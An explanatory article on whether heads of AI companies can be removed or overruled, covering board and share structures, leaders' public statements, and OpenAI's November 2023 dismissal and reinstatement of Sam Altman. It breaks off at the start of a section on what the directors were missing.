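# Lab leaders' claims that no individual should control AGI, and the test of the 2023 OpenAI board crisis

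## What does it take to remove or overrule the head of an AI company?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. Several companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Heads of these companies have said that no one person should control AGI, and that a board, a trust or a government must be able to stop whoever runs the company that builds it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used such a power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back in the job within five days.

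Definitions of AGI vary, even within OpenAI. Its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while *Planning for AGI and beyond* uses the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans". On either definition, controlling AGI would matter more than controlling an ordinary company. A bad chief executive of an ordinary company can waste shareholders' money and harm customers, who can usually go elsewhere. Systems that could do most paid work would be useful to every industry and government, so the person who decided who got them, and with what safeguards, would have power over people who had never dealt with the company. On paper, OpenAI shares this worry. The Charter promises to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and *Built for broad benefit* names individuals, as well as companies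 and governments, among those who should not hold too much power.

### The board, and whoever elects the board

Start-ups that want outside investors often incorporate in Delaware, and OpenAI's nonprofit is also a Delaware corporation. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company or directs the people who do. The chief executive is an officer who holds the post on terms set by the bylaws or the board, so the board normally decides whether to dismiss a chief executive.

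A few directors can be enough to remove a chief executive. Unless the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding document) or bylaws require more, over half of the directors make a quorum and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, that can mean three votes at a meeting of four. Directors can act without a meeting only if all of them consent in writing. A chief executive who is also a director, as is often the case, can block this by refusing to consent, so the others have to hold a meeting, though a conference call is enough.

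Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director, in most companies without giving a reason. Directors cannot remove one another, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains. Shareholders ordinarily cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone*, a law firm's note on a 2015 Delaware case, describes how the court struck down a bylaw that gave shareholders this power, because it took away one of the directors' most important functions. Shareholders can have the power only if the company's certificate of incorporation expressly reserves it for them. Otherwise, an owner with most of the votes who wants a new chief executive must first install directors who will make the change.

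### Arrangements that change who holds the power

Super-voting shares can let a founder with a small stake outvote all the other shareholders combined. Founders and insiders typically get 10 or even 20 votes a share while everyone else gets one, according to Fortune (2026), which names Meta and Google's parent Alphabet among the companies with such shares. A founder who owns 10 of every 100 shares, with ten votes each, casts 100 of the 190 votes. The board can still dismiss the founder, but the founder can then replace the board. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, gives both sides of the argument over these shares: Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders used similar power to fund decade-long bets that paid off, but at many other companies it entrenched failure.

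SpaceX, which has owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI since February 2026, went further when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Under SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class B shares carry ten votes each and their holders elect a majority of the board. Musk owns most of the Class B shares, so he can elect or remove those directors. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) quotes a further clause, under which only a majority vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* put his share of all votes before the offering at roughly 85% and his holding of Class B shares at around 94%, so in practice only he can remove himself from the post.

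The clause is unusual even among companies with super-voting shares. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called it "not common" because boards usually keep the formal power to remove a chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Outvoted shareholders at Google and Facebook could sue in Delaware or sell their shares. SpaceX's investors can still sell, but SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Mint describes a provision under Texas law that stops holders of less than 3% of the stock from suing, along with an arbitration rule that prevents class actions.

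A nonprofit parent separates investment from votes in another way, because a nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Investors can put billions into a subsidiary and have no say in who directs the parent. OpenAI had this structure in 2023. Foley & Lardner, a law firm that reviewed the OpenAI affair in January 2024, notes that start-up boards usually consist of founders, investors' representatives and one or two independent directors, while nonprofit boards look for experts in the mission, people who can bring in donors, and members of the community the nonprofit serves. Nonprofit directors have less reason to protect a profitable chief executive, but they may also have less influence over the investors and employees whose help they need if they dismiss him.

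Commentators disagree about whose interests a nonprofit's directors may lawfully put first. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, by critics of OpenAI's later restructuring, argues that the founders chose the nonprofit form to create a legally enforceable duty to favour the public over investors. Foley & Lardner doubted that this duty let directors serve "all of humanity" and ignore investors and employees altogether.

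A company can let a trust, rather than its investors, choose some of its directors. Delaware law allows a company to give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. A trust can hold these shares without its trustees having any claim on the company's profits. Anthropic has a body of this kind, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust now operates alongside a more elaborate share structure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock in the company's filing for a public offering, only one of which is for sale.

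Public benefit corporation status is easy to overrate as a check on a company's leader. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's for-profit company has been one since October 2025. This status gives directors a lawful reason to dismiss a leader who makes money but damages the public purpose, but it does not change who elects them, and a board that the leader controls is no more likely to act on that reason.

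### Removing a leader and overruling one

Removing a leader means taking them out of office, as OpenAI's board did to Altman on 17 November 2023. Overruling a leader means blocking or reversing a decision while they stay in office. For example, if a chief executive wants to release a new model, the board could overrule him by voting to hold it back for more safety tests.

A board can normally both overrule a chief executive and remove him. To overrule a decision, directors must hear of it in time and understand it well enough to prefer an alternative. Removal requires only a judgement about the person, which they can form over months, but it is much harder to do quietly. The power to overrule also depends on the power to remove, because dismissal is the board's last resort if a chief executive ignores its instructions. If he controls the votes that elect the directors, they have little power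 to enforce those instructions.

### Formal and real authority

A legal right to stop someone has little effect if its holder is too afraid or too poorly informed to use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. People with formal authority often lack real authority. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

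Their explanation is information. In the model a superior (a board, say) and a subordinate (the management) can carry out one project from a list, or none. Each side works to find out what the projects are worth. The board succeeds with probability *E* and the manager with probability *e*. If the board knows, it picks the project it likes best, worth *B* to it, whatever the manager wants. If it does not know, it will not choose blind, because at least one project on the list would be very costly. It does better to accept the manager's proposal. That proposal is worth α*B* to the board on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more closely the two sides' interests agree. Before the cost of its own enquiries, the board can therefore expect

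*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

If the board has a 20% chance of being informed and the manager a 90% chance, the board makes its own choice in 20% of cases. In 72% (0.8 × 0.9), it approves the manager's proposal, and in the remaining 8% neither knows enough to act. The manager has no formal authority, and the board could refuse every proposal. It "rubber-stamps" them, in Aghion and Tirole's word, because it expects, given what it knows, that refusing would leave it worse off.

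A subordinate gains still more power when the superior has too much to supervise, and so learns less about each matter, or has little time, and so makes only a cursory check. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it. Part-time directors at a company that releases new models every few months are in much the same position.

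The subordinate may also have a motive to keep the board uninformed. In the model, he gains from a better-informed board only if the board's preferred project would give him, on average, a larger fraction of his best possible payoff than *e*, his own chance of being informed. If *e* is 90%, for example, the board's choice would have to give him more than 90% of that payoff on average. He therefore has less to gain from informing the directors the more their aims differ from his.

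However, a manager who expects more scrutiny and overruling from the board puts less effort into finding good projects, so the board has to give up some control to preserve his initiative. This is all theory, and Aghion and Tirole admit that systematic evidence on real authority is hard to find because real authority is hard to measure.

A board may have the legal right to act and know all it needs to, yet be unable to act because the people it depends on would leave. Aghion and Tirole's basic model leaves this out. In it, the superior's decisions never leave the subordinate worse off than having no project, so he has no reason to quit. They note that quitting enters naturally once a superior's choice can hurt the subordinate badly, and that an organisation's wish to keep key personnel may affect who gets his way. They also consider a superior who can halt a project after it has begun, but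 only at a loss, and so does it only when the project is bad enough to justify that loss.

Threats to leave fit into that last case. Directors may be certain, and right, that the company needs a new chief executive. But if the best engineers will follow the old one to a competitor and the investors will back him there, dismissing him means losing both groups. The directors may keep him for that reason, or they may dismiss him and then have to take him back. Real authority, in this wider sense, is the ability to make a decision last, given what others can do in response.

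Foley & Lardner wrote that OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but that the backing of investors and more than 90% of employees gave him "the real power". This is an early interpretation, written after the outcome was known but before the inquiry into the dismissal had reported, and it does not prove that the board was bound to lose. It does show why better information may not be enough. Outside experts or a staff of its own would help a board that defers because it cannot judge the issues itself, but they would not help much against a walkout.

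The strength of any check on a lab leader (the chief executive or controlling founder of a company that builds the most capable models) therefore depends on the answers to these questions:

- Who can invoke it, and can the leader replace them first?
- By what vote? On a board of nine, five directors are a simple majority. If the rules require two thirds, it takes six, and a leader who sits on the board survives with three allies.
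- On what information, and does any of it reach them other than through the leader?
- What can the leader and his allies do in reply, both before the decision takes effect and afterwards?

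## What have lab leaders said about who should be able to stop them?

OpenAI's founders were arguing about these questions in 2017, six years before the board dismissed Altman. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research lab with about 55 staff. Its leaders had decided that building AGI would take billions of dollars and that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money. Altman negotiated the terms that August and September with fellow founders Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, who was co-chair and one of the funders.

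Musk wanted to own more than half of the shares and be chief executive. In an email of 13 September he also proposed a board on which he would "unequivocally have initial control", although he expected this to "change quickly". The board would grow to 12 directors, or perhaps 16 if it was "deciding the fate of the world". On a board of 16, Musk's investment round would appoint four directors, giving him 25% of the votes, the least he would accept. However, adding or removing new investors' representatives and independent directors would require the agreement of all but one of the existing directors. Any two directors could therefore block a change, so Musk's four appointees could have kept out the newcomers who were supposed to dilute his control. Musk did not expect these details to matter, because in his experience boards were reasonable and there was "basically never a real hardcore battle"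 in which one vote mattered.

Sutskever and Brockman pulled back a week later, in an email to Musk and Altman headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want this control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They feared that he would hold on to control as AGI came closer, whatever he intended now. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", so it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

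This standard is demanding because it depends on what a leader could do, whatever the leader intends. Sutskever and Brockman also rejected the idea that they could restrain a leader by leaving. When Musk told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power, they answered that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual. In November 2023 a threat to leave did prove powerful, but it came from most of the staff at once, and they made it on the chief executive's behalf.

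Sutskever and Brockman also criticized Altman in the email. They credited him with standing up to Musk when they had not, but wrote that they could not "fully trust" his judgements. They did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and they asked how AGI connected to his "political goals". They also blamed themselves for letting the prospect of financial returns in two or three years distract them from the question of control. Musk ended the talks nine minutes later, and he resigned as co-chair in February 2018.

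OpenAI (2024) published these emails while Musk was suing it, so it had a motive to pick ones that made him look bad. But it left in the doubts about Altman, which ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported at the time. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman asked their partners to design a different company. The test would come when someone other than Musk ran the company and the founders had to decide whether to hold him to the same standard. Sutskever was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023.

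### Boards and trusts

Altman's first plan for OpenAI's board gave it the power to block some releases. In November 2015, a few weeks before OpenAI's launch, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity". Researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. The board would test this promise by refusing consent for something the chief executive wanted to release. But someone would first have to decide that the technology was dangerous enough to need consent, and if the chief executive made that decision, the board might never get to vote.

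By October 2022, OpenAI's side was claiming that the board already had a more drastic power. In 2019 OpenAI had set up a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money while remaining under the nonprofit's control. A draft reply to Musk, which OpenAI published with the emails, defended this structure partly because it "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". Using that power would have wiped out the stakes of the investors the company relied on for its next round of funding, so a board would need to be very sure of itself, or desperate, to use it.

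Altman's best-known claim is that OpenAI's board could fire him. He made it on 22 June 2023 at the Bloomberg Technology Summit in San Francisco, when asked whether the world should trust him. "You shouldn't," he said, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*, a round-up of his remarks there. "No one person should be trusted here." He said he had no super-voting shares and added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." He also said that the governance of AI "belongs to humanity as a whole" and that people should not trust a single company either.

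Altman's statements about shares and the board described OpenAI's existing structure, but his remark about humanity did not, since the public had no vote on who governed the company. Fast Company Middle East summarised his position as a call to give all people democratic control of large AI models in the near future, which would require new institutions.

Altman also said he owned no shares in OpenAI. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, explained that Altman had originally chosen this so that a majority of the nonprofit's board would be independent of the company. A chief executive without shares has less reason to put profit ahead of the mission, but he may have other reasons to keep his job. Altman told the same audience that he got "a lot of selfish benefit" from the job, including impact and a place in interesting conversations. His mentor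 Paul Graham, who founded the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, had told the New York Times that Altman might do work that would not make him richer either because he had enough money or because he liked power.

But earlier that month, in Abu Dhabi, Altman had said that OpenAI would stay private because, once it developed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), it would probably make decisions that "public market investors would view very strangely". *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now* (Shin, 2023) also quotes him as saying that he did not want Wall Street to sue him over "a very strange decision". Shin took this to mean that Altman wanted full autonomy from shareholders.

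The two views are compatible. In Abu Dhabi Altman rejected control by stock-market investors, and in San Francisco he accepted control by a board that did not answer to them. But with fewer outsiders able to object, more depends on the board. If Altman had ever made his very strange decision, the directors would have had to work out whether he was giving up profit for the good of humanity or making an ordinary mistake and describing it as a sacrifice. They would have had no share price or shareholder lawsuit as a warning.

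Less than five months after the Bloomberg interview, the board tested Altman's claim that it could fire him. In March 2024, with Altman back in office, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked whether he trusted himself with the power that would come from building AGI first. Altman replied that neither he nor anyone else should have "total control over OpenAI or over AGI", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. He said he still did not want super-voting control and never had. But he conceded that the board's legal power to fire him "didn't quite work" in practice, which made it harder to repeat his old assurance. In June 2023 he had cited a power that others held over him, but by March 2024 he was mostly stating a preference about how much power he should have, which he could change without anyone else's consent.

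Altman also told Fridman that shareholders can hold an ordinary board to account, but a nonprofit's board answers to no one. He said he would like OpenAI's board to answer to the world as a whole, as far as that was practical. The newsletter thezvi, discussing the interview, agreed that this was a basic unsolved problem but doubted that global elections would solve it, since "the buck has to stop somewhere". Altman's criticism of the board that had just tried to remove him was fair. But a board that is supposed to answer to the whole world is still unaccountable if nobody has a way to enforce that. His wish could be tested only if OpenAI let an outside group vote on its directors and that group elected someone he opposed.

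Anthropic deals with the same problem through the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, can point to the trustees much as Altman pointed to his board in 2023. Replacing directors against the founders' wishes would test the trustees' power over the board. Even if the trust worked perfectly, the public would have had no say in choosing the trustees.

In a 2016 email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*, Musk complained of the "one mind to rule the world philosophy" of DeepMind, the Google AI laboratory that Demis Hassabis co-founded. Tom's Hardware also attributes to Musk a warning that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", but in OpenAI's copy of the emails Sutskever and Brockman wrote those words, describing a fear they shared with Musk. Leading laboratories differ in how easily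 their heads can be replaced. Hassabis works for Alphabet, which can replace him as it can the head of any subsidiary. Mark Zuckerberg's company, Meta, has the super-voting shares that Altman says he does not want. Musk now has much more secure control of SpaceX, and so of xAI, than the "initial control" he asked for at OpenAI. The outcome of a dispute between any of these men and his board would therefore depend on his position in the company, whatever he had said about the dangers of concentrated power.

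### Governments and outside evaluators

In his answer to Fridman, Altman also said that "no company should be making these decisions" and that governments needed to set "rules of the road". He was asking someone else to create the check. Regulation is also easier for him to endorse than a board's power to dismiss him, because a law would bind his competitors too, and he would keep his job while obeying it. His position would really be tested if a regulator he thought was wrong blocked something OpenAI badly wanted, such as the release of its best model.

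Amodei has gone further in admitting that he lacks a mandate. When Anderson Cooper of the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered that no one had. In *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, an opinion piece for the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) presents him as arguing that voters should not decide AI's future, despite his concern about concentrated power. Amodei has also called for elected governments to oversee AI. The two positions are consistent if he wants representatives to set limits instead of holding a direct vote on each question, which is how democracies regulate most technologies. His answer to Cooper acknowledged the lack of a public check but did not create one.

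In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei named AI companies themselves as one of the risks. The warning is somewhat more credible because it goes against his interests, but it gives nobody power over Anthropic. His warning could be tested only if he supported a specific limit on the company and someone enforced it.

Amodei was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way* quotes him as writing that he had "become convinced" that investing in risk prevention was not enough. He also wanted to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that prevention could keep up. He proposed, among other things, embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. The next day he told CBS that these evaluators should have "employee-like" access, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.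 He was also uneasy that a private company was building such a technology, and called for joint oversight by elected governments. The news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators on its own, and that Altman had pledged to match it.

Embedded evaluators could make a board less dependent on what management tells it, because they could read internal documents and talk to engineers themselves. But they would have only an employee's access, and most employees cannot stop a release. If an evaluator found something alarming, the outcome would depend on whom the evaluator could tell and whether those people could act on it. Amodei has promised the access, and is asking governments for the power to act on what evaluators find. The first serious test of his promise would come if evaluators objected to a model that Anthropic was keen to release, and Anthropic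 had to decide whether to let them publish their objections.

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. In CBS News' *Full interview*, Amodei called the move "retaliatory and punitive" and defended the company's "red lines" on government use of its technology. Hegseth was restricting a supplier, not checking whether a model was safe, but the dispute suggests that Amodei's support for government oversight does not extend to every government demand.

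Altman joined the September debate within two days, posting on X on 14 September that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if a very powerful AI were "used by one person or company to impress their worldview onto everyone else". The Western Journal reported that he welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements and thought independent auditors were a good idea, but did not think companies had to wait for legislation before they started. His warning applies to OpenAI as much as to anyone. He was promising voluntary restraint before any legislation and asking Congress for the framework.

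He described that restraint in more detail in a Fortune interview, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He said OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible safety case (a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough). The case would have to show that people could control and monitor the model and that it followed human intentions. OpenAI had already acted on this idea by pausing some training runs to strengthen its safeguards. However, a pause that the chief executive supports is weak evidence that anyone could impose one on him. Stronger evidence would be someone else finding a safety case unconvincing and stopping a model while Altman still wanted to go ahead.

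### The public

In 2026 Altman increasingly described the public as the check on companies like his. In New Delhi on 19 February, he said it would be "disastrously bad" to concentrate all AI power in one company or country, even in the name of safety. He proposed to "heavily democratise" the technology by putting tools in people's hands, according to Rediff's *Sam Altman on AI Democratization & Power Concerns*.

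"Democratise" can mean at least two things here: giving people access to powerful AI, or giving them a say in how it is developed. If everyone can use powerful AI, a company has less of an advantage over its customers, and people can use the technology for purposes its makers never chose. But access can spread the benefits of AI widely without making a chief executive any easier to stop. Using ChatGPT gives nobody a vote on what OpenAI builds next, and the company decides who has access and on what terms, so it could withdraw the tools that were supposed to balance its power.

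In *Our principles*, published on 26 April, Altman (2026) wrote that access to AI was not enough, and that "key decisions about AI" should come from democratic processes and should not be "just made by AI labs". He made this promise in OpenAI's name, and it is his clearest statement that people outside the company should be able to overrule him. He did not say which decisions were key, who would make them, or what would happen if the public and OpenAI disagreed. He also promised that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why its principles changed. That would let critics notice if OpenAI dropped the commitment, but would not let them prevent it.

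Altman had made a more personal version of the argument earlier in April, in a blog post after someone reportedly threw an incendiary device at his house. He wrote that AI had "a real 'ring of power' dynamic" that "makes people do crazy things", and PC Gamer used the first phrase in its headline, *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*. In Tolkien's novels, the ring corrupts even people who want to use it for good, so the comparison is close to Sutskever and Brockman's view of Musk in 2017. Altman's remedy was to "work within the democratic process", although he expected it to be messy and slower than he would like.

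Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* called this a good instinct but argued that OpenAI had fought legislatures' attempts to regulate AI at every turn, for example by lobbying against a California bill that would have set safety standards for leading AI companies. The governor vetoed the bill. Lobbying is a legal part of the democratic process, so OpenAI can oppose a bill without breaking Altman's promise. But a company that stops most rules before they pass will seldom have to show that it would obey one it disliked. Platformer's examples suggest that OpenAI works hard to stop laws it opposes, but they leave open whether Altman would accept such a law if it passed.

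By August Altman was worried that fear of AI could itself concentrate power. He told the podcaster David Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future", and warned that people frightened of losing control of AI might decide to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) read this as a dig at Amodei and an argument against greater government regulation. That reading goes slightly beyond the words it quotes, and three weeks later Altman welcomed a federal framework. There is still a real disagreement over regulation, because a regulator strong enough to stop OpenAI would hold a great deal of power over AI. People who share Altman's fear may see that as another form of concentration, while those who share Amodei's are more likely to think an elected government has a better claim to such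 power than a chief executive.

Altman and Brockman tried to answer both fears in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, their statement of 30 November 2026. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for competition between companies to prevent a concentration of power. They wanted many companies to succeed, rather than "one company" to emerge "as the sole winner" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*). A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Altman added on X that "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become.

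Competition is a limited check on a lab leader. If customers and staff dislike what he is doing, they can go to a rival, and he may lose money and influence. But a rival cannot stop him from releasing a dangerous system, and he may release it sooner for fear that the rival will be first. OpenAI accepted part of this objection, saying that companies needed shared standards so that the more cautious ones would not fall behind.

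The proposal asks others to build something, but it doesn't say who would judge whether a company has met the standards, which matters most for controlling a leader. Mint quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that interpreting the standards will take "some degree of judgment". If each company judges for itself, its chief executive can approve his own next step. A government or an independent body could overrule him, for example when OpenAI says that a model is ready to go past a threshold and the outside body disagrees.

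## What power did OpenAI's board have in November 2023, and why did it use it?

Altman told an audience in June 2023 that OpenAI's board could fire him, and legally he was right. The directors could dismiss him without giving a reason or getting anyone's permission. The investors who had put billions of dollars into OpenAI had no vote on his dismissal.

### A board with no one above it

The nonprofit controlled OpenAI's capped-profit company, whose investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025.

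The nonprofit's directors were also responsible for deciding when OpenAI had achieved AGI. This mattered to Microsoft, the largest investor, because its licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology. The board could have excluded a system from the licence by declaring it AGI.

Microsoft had invested $13 billion without getting a seat on the board (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*). Neither it nor any other investor could vote the directors out. Under the Charter, OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty" (its legal obligation to put someone else's interests first) was to humanity. OpenAI had also warned investors in writing that its duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that there might never be a profit. This warning appears under the heading "IMPORTANT" on the first page of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated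 Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for an investment vehicle.

Microsoft had used this structure as a selling point. On 10 November 2023 its president, Brad Smith, asked a conference in Paris whether people would have more confidence in technology from a nonprofit or from a company "entirely controlled by one human being", by which he meant Zuckerberg's Meta. A week later the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft.

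Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino that the board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally", but that investors would still have a lot of influence because they provided the capital. The directors had all the formal authority, but Microsoft also supplied the computing power that OpenAI's technology ran on, and could threaten to withhold it.

### Four votes out of six

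OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, so the directors elected the board themselves. The January 2016 bylaws, included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) filed with California's charity regulator, made every director a "member" of the corporation. Only members could elect directors, remove them or change the bylaws.

A majority of the members could remove a director, with or without cause, by signing a written consent. They did not have to meet or give notice. Dismissing the chief executive was a little harder. The board could remove any officer without cause, but under the usual Delaware rule it had to meet unless every director consented in writing. A special meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to each director, so Altman and Brockman, who were both directors, would have been warned.

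A majority of the directors could still dismiss Altman without warning him, in two steps. Acting as members, they could first sign a consent removing Altman and Brockman from the board. The remaining directors would then be the whole board and could dismiss Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent. OpenAI did not explain in its public statement which procedure the directors used. It had probably amended the bylaws by 2023, since the 2016 text allows no more than seven directors and the board later had eight. But The Economist relied on the 2016 text when it described the directors' powers that November.

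The first board had three members: Altman, Musk and an OpenAI employee, Chris Clark. Brockman and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity Open Philanthropy, had joined by 2017. Musk left in 2018, but by 2019 there were eight directors. Several more then left, and by November 2023 only six remained:

- Altman, the chief executive
- Brockman, OpenAI's president, who chaired the board
- Sutskever, the chief scientist
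- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Removing Altman required a majority of the six-member board, or four votes. Assuming that he and Brockman would both vote to keep him, the other four all had to agree. If Sutskever, the only employee among those four, had sided with his fellow founders, the vote would have tied at three each and Altman would have stayed.

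In October 2025, Sutskever gave sworn evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He said he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible until several directors left in quick succession, leaving a board majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

The departures helped Sutskever because of who had left, not because the board was smaller. On a board of eight, a majority was five votes, so Altman's opponents could have done without one of the six directors other than Altman and Brockman. On a board of six, a majority was four votes, so they needed all four of the other directors.

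### Sutskever's memo and Murati's complaints

The fullest evidence of the directors' reasons comes from Sutskever's deposition and from the trial of Musk's lawsuit in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. His lawyers therefore wanted to make Altman look dishonest, while OpenAI's lawyers wanted to show that the board had acted carelessly, and both partly succeeded.

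Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal. She described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She said the process started when Sutskever came to her with his own concerns.

Sutskever then discussed Altman with Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked if Sutskever had screenshots to support his claims. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of "pitting his execs against one another". When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked him what action he had thought appropriate, he answered "Termination." He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

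Reports of the trial differ on how long Sutskever spent preparing his case against Altman. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026), he testified that he had gathered evidence for about a year. A CNN report carried in Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) puts it at months. In his deposition, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for a year and wrote the memo because the independent directors asked for it. The one-year figure may therefore better describe how long he had doubts about Altman than how long he worked on the memo.

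Much of the memo depended on Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who supplied most or all of the screenshots. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever admitted that he had not checked several of the claims Murati passed on. For example, he had written that Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's founder, later said instead that he had asked Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI, and that Altman chose OpenAI.

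In a more serious charge, about safety, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about the deployment safety board (DSB), which reviewed models before release. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. In 2023 he thought he knew whether the safety board had reviewed the model at issue, GPT-4 Turbo, and whether Altman had wanted it to, but he was relying on what others had told him. By the time of his deposition, he did not know either. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

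Sutskever did have first-hand knowledge of some incidents. He testified that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. In the memo, he also complained that Altman was indecisive. Before Amodei left to found Anthropic, he had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these demands, and thought he should have rejected them. Altman's indecision may have been bad management, but it is much weaker evidence of dishonesty.

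In the memo, Sutskever also suggested that the directors talk to other people at OpenAI, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether the directors did. When Eddy asked why he himself had not spoken to other employees named in the memo, he said it "didn't occur" to him.

Murati confirmed some of her complaints under oath. In recorded testimony reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she said Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She testified that he was sometimes deceptive with her and others, set executives against one another and undermined her in her job. Her testimony shows that Sutskever did not invent her grievances, and means there are at least two witnesses to Altman's treatment of executives. Although she agreed with Sutskever about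 much of Altman's behaviour, Murati had wanted him to remain chief executive, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification after they dismissed him.

Altman rejected all of this. Molo listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice. When Molo asked if he was completely trustworthy, he answered, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He accepted only that he had heard people call him a liar. These broad denials do not settle what he told Murati or Pachocki.

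The two main accusers, Murati and Sutskever, have each founded an AI company since leaving OpenAI, so they compete with Altman. But Sutskever could have lost a great deal of money by damaging OpenAI. He estimated at the trial that his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion, and he thought it was probably paying his legal fees. He also admitted mistakes that made him look careless, which makes the rest of his evidence somewhat easier to believe.

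### What the directors were missing

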